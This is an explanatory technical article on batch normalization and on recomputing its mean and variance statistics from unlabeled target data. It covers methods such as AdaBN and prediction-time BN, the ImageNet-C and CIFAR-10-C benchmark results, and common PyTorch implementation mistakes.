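# Recomputing batch-normalization statistics on unlabeled target data

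## What does batch normalization store, and why can it fail on new data?

Batch normalization (BN) is a neural-network layer that uses means and variances to put the numbers passing through the network on a common scale. During training, the layer computes these statistics afresh for each group of examples and stores long-run averages of them to use after training. When the network is used on a different kind of data, such as foggy photographs or scans from an unfamiliar machine, the layer still applies the averages from its training data, and the network's accuracy can fall sharply. Recalibration replaces those averages, wholly or in part, with values estimated from the new data. It needs no labels and doesn't change the network's learned weights.

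*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the layer as a way to train networks faster. With the layer added and the training settings adjusted, an image classifier matched the original classifier's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021), a review of the layer's pitfalls, noted that nearly all leading convolutional networks by then contained it.

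### Channels and the formula

A convolutional layer passes small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, called a channel (or feature map). The numbers are called activations. For example, a filter that detects vertical edges gives high activations wherever the image has such edges.

BN standardizes each channel, which in the vocabulary of Huang, Qin and colleagues' survey *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020) means centering it on zero and scaling it to a variance of 1. Take a batch of B images and a channel of height H and width W. The batch supplies m = B × H × W activations x for that channel, and the layer computes:

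μ = (1/m) Σ x

σ² = (1/m) Σ (x − μ)²

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the mean, σ² the variance and y the output. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Its default is 0.00001 in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library (*Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*). The scale γ and the shift β are learned, starting from 1 and 0. Ioffe and Szegedy added them because standardizing can limit what a layer can represent. If the original activations were the best ones to pass on, training could restore them by setting γ to the standard deviation and β to the mean.

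Each channel has one μ, one σ², one γ and one β, shared across all images and positions. With 32 images and a channel of 56 by 56 positions, the mean averages 100,352 activations. The layer doesn't store how channels vary together. Ioffe and Szegedy considered also removing the correlations between features, but decided against it, partly because of the computation required.

Gradient descent, which adjusts weights to reduce the error on labeled examples, sets γ and β. The stored mean and variance come from averaging instead. Wu and Johnson treat their estimation as a second phase of training, which usually takes little computation and needs no labels. Anyone with a trained network and some unlabeled images can therefore redo the second phase without repeating the first.

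### Training and deployment

During training, a network processes small random batches and takes μ and σ² from the current batch, so its output for one image depends on the other images in that batch. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this randomness helped the network generalize. Once the network was in use, they wanted the same input always to give the same output, so they fixed the statistics at the end of training. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) justify stored averages the same way in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, because they make each prediction independent of the test batch's size and the other examples in it.

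With the statistics fixed, BN reduces to a linear function with two constants per channel:

y = a·x + b, where a = γ / √(σ² + ε) and b = β − a·μ

Both constants depend on the training data alone. No property of the new images can alter them.

The original procedure obtained the stored values by running many training batches through the finished network and averaging their statistics. Most software now keeps a running average instead, which it updates at every training step:

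stored value ← (1 − α) · stored value + α · batch value

PyTorch calls α the momentum and sets it to 0.1 by default. The stored mean starts at 0 and the stored variance at 1. With α = 0.1, the latest 22 batches carry about 90% of the weight. Wu and Johnson instead use "momentum" for the weight on the old value, so their 0.9 is equivalent to PyTorch's 0.1.

A running average only approximates the statistics of the current network, because it includes batches processed with older weights. Wu and Johnson measured the effect on error by comparing running averages with statistics recomputed on training images after freezing the weights. They used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In a run with batches of 8,192 images, the running averages gave a validation error of 52.8% at epoch 30 of 100, against 39.4% for the recomputed statistics.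 By the end of training, the errors were 24.0% and 23.7%. The gap stayed large only for a network that normalized over two images at a time, where the running averages still raised the error by 3.5 percentage points at the end. The stored statistics of a finished network trained with ordinary batches therefore describe its training data well, so if the network fails on new data, the averaging is probably not the cause.

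### Source, target and two kinds of shift

The source data are the data used in training, and the target data are the different data on which the model must now predict. The source distribution is p, the target distribution is q, and each input x has a label y. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that no method can correct a model from unlabeled data without some assumption about what p and q have in common. Two such assumptions are common.

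Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the label for a given input stays the same (p(x) ≠ q(x), but p(y | x) = q(y | x)). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that must then sort cartoons of them.

Under label shift, the classes change in frequency (p(y) ≠ q(y)), but each class looks the same as before (p(x | y) = q(x | y)). Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector built when 0.1% of patients had the disease and still in use during a January outbreak. Sick patients' X-rays look the same as before, but many more patients are sick. The probability of a label given an input also changes, since a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia in an epidemic than in an ordinary month.

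Either shift can change a channel's statistics. The mean of a channel over a dataset is the average of its class means, weighted by how common each class is. Suppose a channel averages 4 on X-rays with pneumonia and 0 on the rest. If the share of pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, the channel's mean rises from 0.004 to 0.2, even though the X-rays in each class look the same as before.

The term "covariate shift" has two meanings in this literature. Ioffe and Szegedy used "internal covariate shift" to mean that a layer's inputs keep changing during training as the weights before it change, and they proposed BN as a remedy. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, set this training hypothesis aside and deal with a change in the data after training has ended. For example, fog or blur alters the pixels of a frog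 picture, but the right answer is still "frog".

After such a change, the constants a and b no longer suit the channel. Its standardized activations no longer have mean 0 and variance 1, as they did when the later layers were trained. Nado and colleagues describe the resulting activations as outside the range seen in training, where there is no reason to expect accurate predictions or sensible confidence. Chang, You and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Specific Batch Normalization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, likewise consider it inappropriate for source and target to share a mean and variance when they differ greatly.

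### One channel worked through

If a channel's activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the source data, the layer stores μ = 0 and σ² = 1. If we also set γ = 1 and β = 0 and ignore ε, the layer passes each activation on clean images through unchanged.

A corruption might turn every activation x into 0.5x + 2, for example if low contrast halves the spread and added brightness raises the mean. The layer still subtracts the stored mean of 0 and divides by the stored standard deviation of 1, so the next layer receives 0.5x + 2.

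The mean of the corrupted activations is 0.5 × 0 + 2 = 2, and their standard deviation is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the target statistics, and computing them takes only the activations themselves. With them the layer gives:

((0.5x + 2) − 2) / 0.5 = x

| Clean activation | After the corruption | Output with stored statistics | Output with re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2 |
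| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 |

A rectifier usually follows BN and replaces negative numbers with zero. If the clean activations follow a bell curve, the rectifier sets half of them to zero, and the pattern of zero and nonzero positions carries information about the image. After the corruption, an output under the stored statistics is negative only where x was below −4, or about 3 times in 100,000, so the channel is nonzero almost everywhere regardless of the image.

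The argument holds for any γ and β. The clean output is γx + β. The stored statistics turn it into 0.5γx + 2γ + β, with half the spread and an offset of 2γ, while the re-estimated statistics restore γx + β. ε has little effect. At PyTorch's default, the recovered value of x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) is off by less than two parts in 100,000. Apart from this error, recovery is exact in this example because the corruption consists only of a single scaling and a single shift.

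A real network has many BN layers, and the inputs of later layers depend on the earlier ones. *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network* (2022) therefore defines a layer's ideal stored statistics as the mean and variance of its input when the test data pass through the preceding part of the network. These values depend on both the network and the test data, so statistics that were right for the source data can be wrong for the target data.

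In the conclusion of the 2015 paper that introduced BN, Ioffe and Szegedy said they planned to investigate whether a normalized network could generalize to new distributions with "just a recomputation of the population means and variances".

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Much of the later evidence comes from one benchmark, ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and applied 15 types of corruption by algorithm:

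| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption types comes in five severities, from barely visible to extreme, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set and 3.75 million images. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images, so no two have the same fog. The rules discourage training on these corruptions. Four extra types are provided for tuning methods: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Some papers also report results on these. Nado and colleagues, for instance, evaluate on all 19 types, or 95 versions. CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images in ten classes.

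The usual summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). Let E(c, s) be the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error for c divides the model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

CE(c) = [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] / [E_AlexNet(c, 1) + … + E_AlexNet(c, 5)]

The mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 test corruptions, written as a percentage, and lower is better. If a model misclassifies 60% of foggy images on average and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the model's corruption error for fog is 75. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has an mCE of 104.4 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, even though it makes slightly fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean images.

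An mCE of 60 therefore does not mean that the model gets 60% of the images wrong. Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives the corruptions unequal influence. One percentage point of error adds 2 points of corruption error where AlexNet fails on half the images, but only 1.1 where it fails on 90%. Many papers report the plain average error or accuracy next to the mCE for this reason. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), which reports both scores, mentions that research groups have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, so a gap of a few tenths between two papers may not be due to their methods.

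The standard evaluation also requires a model to classify each image alone, without using other images that have the same corruption. Schneider and colleagues call this the ad hoc scenario and consider it too restrictive for many applications, since a dirty lens or a sandstorm affects many consecutive images in the same way. They propose also reporting adapted scores, with up to all 50,000 images of a given corruption and severity used to estimate the statistics. An adapted mCE therefore reflects information that an ordinary mCE does not, and comparing the two measures the value of that information as well as the quality of the model.

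## How are the statistics recomputed?

The four basic recalibration procedures differ in which target images supply the new means and variances and in how soon the network can start predicting.

### Four procedures

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation*, introduced adaptive batch normalization (AdaBN), which makes two passes over the target set. The first pass computes each channel's mean and variance from its activations on all the target images. The second pass makes predictions on those images, using the new values in the BN formula. All trained parameters, including γ and β, stay unchanged, and the method has no setting to tune.

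A large target set produces too many activations to hold in memory, so Li and colleagues used an algorithm that updates the mean and variance as the data come in. Suppose that n activations have given mean μ and variance σ², and a new batch supplies m more with mean μ_B and variance σ_B². With d = μ_B − μ, the combined values are:

new mean = μ + d · m/(n + m)

new variance = (nσ² + mσ_B²)/(n + m) + d² · nm/(n + m)²

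In prediction-time BN, the method of Nado and colleagues, each layer computes the mean and variance of the current batch, normalizes the batch with them, and then discards them. This requires no separate first pass, and Nado and colleagues describe it as a one-line change to the code.

One procedure computes the statistics from the first target batch and reuses them for all later target data. Another keeps a running average over the stream of target data. *Kitting in the Wild through Online Domain Adaptation* (2018) used a running average on a robot, updating its BN statistics from the images it took while working.

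In the pseudocode below, `measure(X)` runs batch X through the network, with every BN layer normalizing by the statistics of X, and returns those statistics. `predict(X, S)` runs X through the network with the BN layers normalizing by the statistics S instead.

```
AdaBN
    S = combine measure(X) over all target batches X
    for each batch X:  output predict(X, S)

Prediction-time BN
    for each batch X:  output predict(X, measure(X))

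Frozen first batch
    S = measure(first batch)
    for each batch X:  output predict(X, S)

Running average
    S = source statistics
    for each batch X:
        S = (1 - α)·S + α·measure(X)
        output predict(X, S)
```

For prediction-time BN, a single forward pass does the work of both functions.

Method names vary between papers. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) calls the per-batch method "BN-adapt". *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026), a framework for testing adaptation methods under time limits, uses "AdaBN" for a method that recomputes the statistics on every batch and also accumulates a running average. An "AdaBN" result in a recent paper may therefore not come from the two-pass procedure of 2016.

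### Recalibrating one layer changes the inputs to the next

Li and colleagues' listing of the algorithm goes through the neurons one by one but does not specify which statistics earlier layers should use while later ones are being recomputed, and this choice matters. In the previous section's example, a corruption turned each activation x in a channel into 0.5x + 2. Suppose the network multiplies this channel's normalized output by 3 and passes it to a second BN layer, with no rectifier in between. On clean images the second layer receives 3x, so it has stored a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.

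If we measure both layers while the network still uses its source statistics, we get a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first layer, which is correct. But that layer still outputs 0.5x + 2, so the second layer receives 1.5x + 6, and we get a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for it. Once we install both sets of values, the first layer outputs x again and the second receives 3x. The second layer's statistics were measured on its old input, so it outputs (3x − 6)/1.5 = 2x − 4 instead of x.

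Measuring in batch mode avoids this because every BN layer normalizes by the current batch's statistics, so the first layer already outputs x and the second layer measures 3x. One forward pass then gives consistent statistics for all layers, and they are exact if the batch holds the entire target set.

A batch that large usually doesn't fit in memory, and the alternative is to average the statistics over several smaller ones. The first BN layer's statistics stay just as accurate, because no earlier BN layer affects its inputs. Deeper layers receive inputs that were normalized slightly differently in each batch, and the errors accumulate with depth. Wu and Johnson measured the effect on clean ImageNet photographs by splitting the same 10,000 images into batches of different sizes. For a ResNet-50 trained with normalization over only two images at a time, the validation error was 34.4% with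 batches of 2, 32.3% with batches of 10, and 32.0% both with batches of 100 and with all 10,000 images in one batch. For a network that normalized over the more usual 32 images at a time in training, batches of 100 and the single large batch both gave 23.5%.

Going layer by layer removes the remaining error. The procedure fixes the first k − 1 BN layers at their final target statistics, runs all the data through with only layer k in batch mode, combines the results for that layer, and moves on to layer k + 1. The batch size then doesn't affect the result. But the computation grows with the square of the depth. ResNet-50 has 53 BN layers, so it needs 53 passes over the data. Even if each pass stops at the layer it measures, the total is equivalent to about 27 full passes, assuming all layers take the same amount of computation. Wu and Johnson present the method as a way to check the faster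 approximation, which they consider good enough with large batches.

### How many images, and in what order

Li and colleagues tested how much target data AdaBN needs by estimating the statistics on random subsets and predicting on the whole target set. Statistics from a single batch of 64 images gave better accuracy than the source statistics in both transfers they tried. In the larger transfer, the results were very stable beyond 100 batches. Wu and Johnson found that 1,000 to 10,000 images were enough for stable results on ImageNet, though they re-estimated the statistics on the training data.

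These numbers are statistically plausible. The standard error of the mean of n independent values is the standard deviation divided by √n, which is 12.5% of a standard deviation for 64 values, 4.5% for 500 and 1% for 10,000. Each image supplies many activations per channel, but neighboring activations tend to be similar, so the effective n is usually between the number of images and the number of activations.

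The order of the images can matter too. In the combining rule above, the term with d² accounts for differences between batch means. A simpler rule averages the batch variances and leaves this term out. If the batches are random samples, both rules are correct on average (after a small-sample correction), and Wu and Johnson show that the rule with the extra term is less noisy. But the simpler rule underestimates the variance if the data are sorted. Suppose a channel has mean 1 and variance 1 in a batch from one scanner, and mean 3 and variance 1 in the next batch, from another scanner. The variance over both batches is 2, but the simpler rule gives 1. Shuffling the target set before measuring largely prevents this problem.

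### Choosing the step size of a running average

A running average needs a value for α, the weight of the newest batch. After k batches, the initial source statistics still have a weight of (1 − α)^k. With α = 0.1, this weight falls to 10% after 22 batches. For random batches, however, the variance of the running average settles at α/(2 − α) times that of a single batch, so with α = 0.1 it never becomes more precise than a plain average of 19 batches. With α = 0.01, it becomes as precise as a plain average of 199 batches, but the weight of the source statistics takes about 230 batches to fall to 10%.

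*The Norm Must Go On* (2021) ran into this trade-off when adaptation with a fixed α was either unstable or slow. Its method shrinks α as more data arrive. It also turns each image into a small batch, which made the process more stable. *Unsupervised BatchNorm Adaptation (UBNA)* (2020) had already used a shrinking α for image segmentation, and *Source-Free Online Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation of Satellite Images under Image Degradation* (2024) does the same because a large α makes the statistics sensitive to outliers. Once α is very small, however, the average can hardly follow further changes in the data.

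A simple schedule sets α = 1/(k + 1) for the k-th batch, which weights all target batches equally and treats the source statistics as one more batch. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) uses this schedule for a similar correction in transformers, which do not have BN layers.

The program can update the average either before or after it predicts on a batch. *Incremental Real-Time Personalization in Human Activity Recognition Using Domain Adaptive Batch Normalization* (2020) describes collecting a small batch, updating the estimates, and then normalizing the batch with them. One part of the transformer method predicts first, so no batch contributes to its own normalization in that part. Predicting first makes the statistics one batch out of date, but an image's prediction then depends only on that image and earlier batches.

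### Dependence on the rest of the batch

Under prediction-time BN, the same input can produce different outputs depending on the other inputs in its batch. If a channel's activations for three inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the layer turns the 1 into −1.22 (before applying γ and β). If they are −1, 0 and 1, it turns the 1 into +1.22. A rectifier would then set the first result to zero and keep the second. An attacker who can place an input in the batch could therefore alter the outputs for other inputs.

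Evaluations now often separate the two situations. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) reports results under two protocols. The "test-batch" protocol normalizes each image with the statistics of its evaluation batch, while the "batch-independent" protocol forbids this for every method. The paper uses the batch-independent protocol as its main one because a network that takes its statistics from the test images has already adapted to them.

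Nado and colleagues tested whether recomputation helps only when the statistics come from the same batch that the model is classifying. For each corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, they stored the statistics of the first batch of 500 images and reused them for all later batches. Performance was only slightly worse than when they recomputed the statistics for every batch. Most of the gain therefore comes from using statistics that suit the corruption. A system can keep most of that gain with stored statistics, and each later prediction then doesn't depend on the other images in its batch.

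The test favored frozen statistics because all images in each set had the same corruption at the same severity. The first 500 frames of a video, however, might show a single street, so their statistics would reflect that street as well as the weather.

### Data, delay and memory

| Procedure | Target data needed first | Delay | Does a prediction depend on the other inputs in its batch? |
|---|---|---|---|
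| AdaBN | The whole set, or a large sample | One extra pass before any prediction | No, but it depends on the set used for measuring |
| Prediction-time BN | The current batch | Every batch must fill up | Yes |
| Frozen first batch | One batch | Only the first batch must fill up | Only in the first batch |
| Running average, update first | The current batch | Every batch must fill up | Yes, with weight α |
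| Running average, predict first | None | None | No |

Nado and colleagues found that prediction-time BN worked well with 100 images per batch on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and gained little from larger batches. A single camera that takes 30 frames per second needs 3.3 seconds to supply 100 images. A server that pools frames from 50 such cameras collects 100 images in under 0.1 seconds, but the statistics then average over 50 different scenes.

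Recomputing the statistics adds little time to inference. Sreeram and colleagues timed a ResNet-50 on batches of 64 images with a desktop graphics card. Ordinary inference took 38.7 milliseconds per batch, and recomputing the statistics raised this to 41.1 milliseconds, or 6% more. Tent, which also trains γ and β on each batch, took 97.1 milliseconds. When batches arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, the network that recomputed its statistics processed 97.2% of them.

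Recomputing the statistics also takes little memory. ResNet-50 has 26,560 BN channels, and their means and variances take up about 0.2 megabytes. Measuring them uses less memory than training with the same batch size because it doesn't require backpropagation, the step that computes how to change the weights.

Fixed statistics also let software merge each BN layer into the neighboring convolution, because the layer then computes only a·x + b with constant a and b. Wu and Johnson describe this merging as a standard step before deployment. Prediction-time BN rules it out because a and b change with every batch. Recalibration has to happen before merging, since a merged network has no separate BN layers left to recalibrate.

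### Common mistakes in code

This PyTorch code carries out the measuring pass of AdaBN for an image network:

```
model.eval()                        # dropout off
for m in model.modules():
    if isinstance(m, torch.nn.BatchNorm2d):
        m.reset_running_stats()     # mean 0, variance 1, counter 0
        m.momentum = None           # plain average over batches
        m.train()                   # batch mode for this layer only
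with torch.no_grad():
    for x in target_batches:
        model(x)
model.eval()
```

Switching the whole network to training mode, a common shortcut, also turns on dropout, which sets random activations to zero and scales up the rest. At a dropout rate of 0.5, an activation with mean 0 and variance 1 keeps its mean, but its variance doubles. A BN layer directly after the dropout would store a variance of 2, so its outputs would be too small by a factor of √2 once dropout is off again.

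The momentum setting causes two kinds of error. In PyTorch, `None` gives a plain average over batches by weighting each new batch by one over the number of batches counted so far. Without the reset, the count continues from training. After 450,000 training steps, the first target batch would get a weight of about 1 in 450,000, and recalibration would change almost nothing. Libraries also define the setting differently. MindSpore's *Function Differences with torch.nn.BatchNorm2d* lists a MindSpore default of 0.9, which is the weight on the old value.

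The plain average gives every batch the same weight, whatever its size. Splitting 50,000 images into batches of 64 leaves a last batch of 16, and each image in it counts four times as much as an image in a full batch. Dropping the last batch solves the problem. PyTorch also averages the batch variances without the d² term, which accounts for differences between batch means, so the target data need shuffling to keep those differences small.

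A forward pass in training mode changes the stored statistics even when the program computes no gradients. Wu and Johnson noticed open-source code that had trained on its validation set this way, sometimes by accident. It is therefore sensible to save a copy of the source statistics before starting. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) gives a simple check to run afterwards, which is to measure how far each channel's mean has moved in units of the new standard deviation. In the one-channel example, the mean moves from 0 to 2 and the new standard deviation is 0.5, so the shift is 4 units. If every channel's shift is near zero on visibly corrupted images, the update probably failed.

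Another mistake is to assume that evaluation mode always freezes a model's normalization statistics. A PyTorch BN layer uses stored statistics only if it is in evaluation mode and has running buffers, the variables that hold those statistics. Sreeram and colleagues point out that many implementations of test-time adaptation clear the buffers at setup. Such a model recomputes the statistics for every batch even in evaluation mode, so it still does the extra computation, and its output for each input still depends on the others in the batch.

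Restoring the buffers helps only if they hold good estimates. With α = 0.1, buffers that start at mean 0 and variance 1 still give these placeholder values a weight of 15% after 18 batches. Sreeram and colleagues gave ETA, another method that trains γ and β, one second of total adaptation time on each corruption in ImageNet-C, which it used up within 18 of 781 batches. The model was then frozen with its immature running statistics and got 0.1% of the remaining images right, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. When they kept the source statistics in the buffers instead, accuracy over the whole stream rose from 1.6% to 66.5% on brightened images and from 0.5% to 22.7% on images with impulse noise. In Nado and colleagues' experiment, the first batch completely replaced the stored values, so the frozen statistics contained no placeholder values.

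## How much does recomputation help on synthetic corruptions?

On ImageNet-C, a standard ResNet-50 classifies about 39% of images correctly with its source statistics and up to 51% with target statistics. It gets 76% right on clean ImageNet images, so recomputing the statistics recovers a little under a third of the accuracy lost to the corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, recomputation recovers about half.

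### Four experiments on ImageNet-C

Schneider and colleagues used the pretrained ResNet-50 from torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models, and recomputed its statistics on all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity. This lowered mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Adding layers helps less, as ResNet-152, which is three times as deep, has an mCE of 69.3 with its source statistics.

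Nado and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 and reached an mCE of 60.28 with prediction-time BN on batches of 100. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) drew 32 random images from each corrupted set, computed the statistics once, and used them to classify the whole set. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) applied AdaBN with access to the whole target set.

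| Experiment | Network | Images behind each set of statistics | Corruption types | Accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | torchvision ResNet-50 | 50,000 | 15 | 39.2% → 50.7% | 76.7 → 62.2 |
| Nado and colleagues | own ResNet-50 | 100 | 19 | | 60.28 after |
| Benz and colleagues | torchvision ResNet-50 | 32 | 15 | 39.2% → 48.7% | 76.7 → 64.9 |
| Burns and Steinhardt | torchvision ResNet-50 | whole target set | 15 | 38.1% → 46.9% | |

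Benz and colleagues gained less than Schneider and colleagues because of sample size. Both used the same network with the same starting scores. When Schneider and colleagues used batches of 32, their mCE was 64.5, close to the 64.9 that Benz and colleagues reported.

The choice of corruptions explains only a small part of Nado and colleagues' lower mCE. Schneider and colleagues' error rates for the four extra corruption types imply an average corruption error of about 59.7 after recalibration, so averaging over all 19 types would lower their mCE from 62.2 to about 61.7. Nado and colleagues' smaller batches would raise the mCE slightly. The rest of the difference probably comes from the network, which Nado and colleagues trained with their own settings.

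Burns and Steinhardt's result is harder to explain. They used the same pretrained network, the same 15 corruption types and all the target images, but gained 8.8 points of accuracy instead of 11.5. Their starting accuracy was also 1.1 points lower, which suggests they processed the images differently.

Image processing can change accuracy by more than three percentage points. The source statistics come from training images augmented with random cropping and similar changes, so Burns and Steinhardt also tried augmenting the target images in the same way before estimating their statistics. They still classified unaugmented test images. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 83.6% to 86.7%, but lowered it on ImageNet-C from 46.9% to 43.3%.

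### Other networks and robust training

Schneider and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 25 pretrained torchvision models with BN, from small mobile networks to wide residual networks, using batches of 2,000 images. The mCE fell for every model, typically by about 10 points. With 32 images, Benz and colleagues raised the accuracy of VGG-19, an older design, from 35.4% to 45.5%, and of Wide ResNet-101 from 46.3% to 51.7%.

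Results on CIFAR-10-C were similar. Burns and Steinhardt raised the accuracy of a 40-layer WideResNet from 72.3% to 83.6%. Benz and colleagues tested eight networks and found gains ranging from 4.8 points for ResNet-20, the least accurate, to 10.9 points for a DenseNet.

Schneider and colleagues also tested networks whose training was meant to make them robust:

| Training method | mCE, source statistics | mCE, target statistics | Reduction |
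|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 62.2 | 14.5 |
| Stylized images | 69.3 | 59.5 | 9.8 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4 | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49.4 | 11.0 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 | 8.2 |
| Assemble Net | 52.3 | 50.1 | 2.2 |

AugMix and DeepAugment train a network on heavily altered images, and Assemble Net combines many training and design techniques. Most of these networks gained less than the ordinary network, presumably because their training had already dealt with part of the problem. But a low starting mCE doesn't by itself mean a small gain. DeepAugment + AugMix started within 1.3 points of Assemble Net and gained almost four times as much. With recalibration, it set a record for a ResNet-50 at the time.

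Recomputing the statistics helped even more when networks had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on images with tiny perturbations chosen to fool them. Benz and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 models trained this way on ImageNet. Recomputation raised one model's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 31.1% to 46.9% and the other's from 23.8% to 38.1%, while the ordinary ResNet-50 gained 9.5 points in the same test. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, however, networks pretrained on billions of images gained nothing.

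### How many images are enough?

Schneider and colleagues found that recalibration without the source statistics needed about 8 images per batch to beat the unadapted ResNet-50. The table shows how the mCE falls as batch size increases. For the runs in the table, they gave the source statistics the weight of one additional image, which makes little difference except in the smallest batches.

| Images per batch | mCE | Share of the full 14.5-point gain |
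|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | none (worse than source statistics) |
| 4 | 81.1 | none (worse than source statistics) |
| 8 | 71.6 | 35% |
| 16 | 66.8 | 68% |
| 32 | 64.5 | 84% |
| 64 | 63.3 | 92% |
| 128 | 62.8 | 96% |
| 512 | 62.4 | 99% |

Recomputing the statistics from 32 to 64 images gives most of the gain. With a single image, the network does worse than AlexNet, but giving the source statistics more weight can produce a gain even then.

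The number of target images needed for recomputation to improve accuracy depends on how badly the source statistics fit. Gaussian noise severely reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and in this case Benz and colleagues saw a clear improvement with only 2 images. They found no significant further gain beyond 32 images.

### Which corruptions gain and which lose?

A benchmark average can hide losses on individual corruptions. In August 2026, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* reported results for each of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C. The network was a WideResNet-28-10 trained without special robustness measures. Each combination had 10,000 images, and the network recomputed its statistics on every batch of 200.

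Recalibration raised accuracy by 12.17 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.40 to 15.10. The gain grew steadily with severity:

| Severity | Source statistics | Target statistics | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 11.6 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 15.7 |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 23.1 |

At severity 5, recalibration removed more than half of the network's errors. The unadapted network did worst on impulse noise at severity 5, where recalibration raised accuracy from 27.1% to 63.7%.

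Recomputation lowered accuracy in 7 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity: brightness at severities 1 to 3, fog at severities 1 and 2, and contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate in all seven, so there was little to correct. At brightness severity 1, the loss was only 0.79 points.

The ranking of corruption categories doesn't carry over to ImageNet-C. The next table compares the 2026 results with those for Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50, calculated from the average errors they report for each category.

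| Category | Gain on CIFAR-10-C | Gain on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 points | 14.9 points |
| Blur | 14.4 points | 9.2 points |
| Digital | 7.3 points | 12.8 points |
| Weather | 4.6 points | 10.0 points |

Recomputation helps most with noise on both benchmarks, but blur ranks second on one and last on the other. The unadapted networks differ too much to support a general ranking of corruption types. For instance, the CIFAR-10 network stays fairly accurate under weather corruptions, while the ImageNet network misclassifies more than half of the images.

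The accuracy losses can be much larger with a smaller network and smaller batches. When Benz and colleagues recalibrated a ResNet-20 on 32 images, its accuracy, averaged over severities, fell on elastic transformation, JPEG compression, snow, fog and brightness. At severity 3, its accuracy on brightened images fell from 90.4% to 82.6%.

To see how much improvement was possible, they trained a separate ResNet-20 on each corruption at this severity. The network trained on brightened images reached 91.6%, so recalibration could have gained about one point at most. On Gaussian noise, recalibration raised accuracy from 33.4% to 62.3%, while a network trained on the noise reached 87.6%. Recalibrating with unlabeled images therefore improved accuracy about half as much as training on the noise did.

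Recomputation hurt less often on ImageNet-C. Schneider and colleagues, using all 50,000 images and averaging over severities, found that performance improved on every corruption. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) used batches of 128 at severity 3 and found a loss on only one of 19 corruption types, defocus blur, where accuracy fell from 38.0% to 37.2%. Accuracy on contrast rose by 18.1 points in the same test, although recomputation had lowered accuracy on mild contrast changes in CIFAR-10-C.

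### Confidence as well as accuracy

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

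Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. With AdaBN, Burns and Steinhardt reduced the ECE from 12.0 to 5.2 percentage points on ImageNet-C and from 21.5 to 11.3 on CIFAR-10-C.

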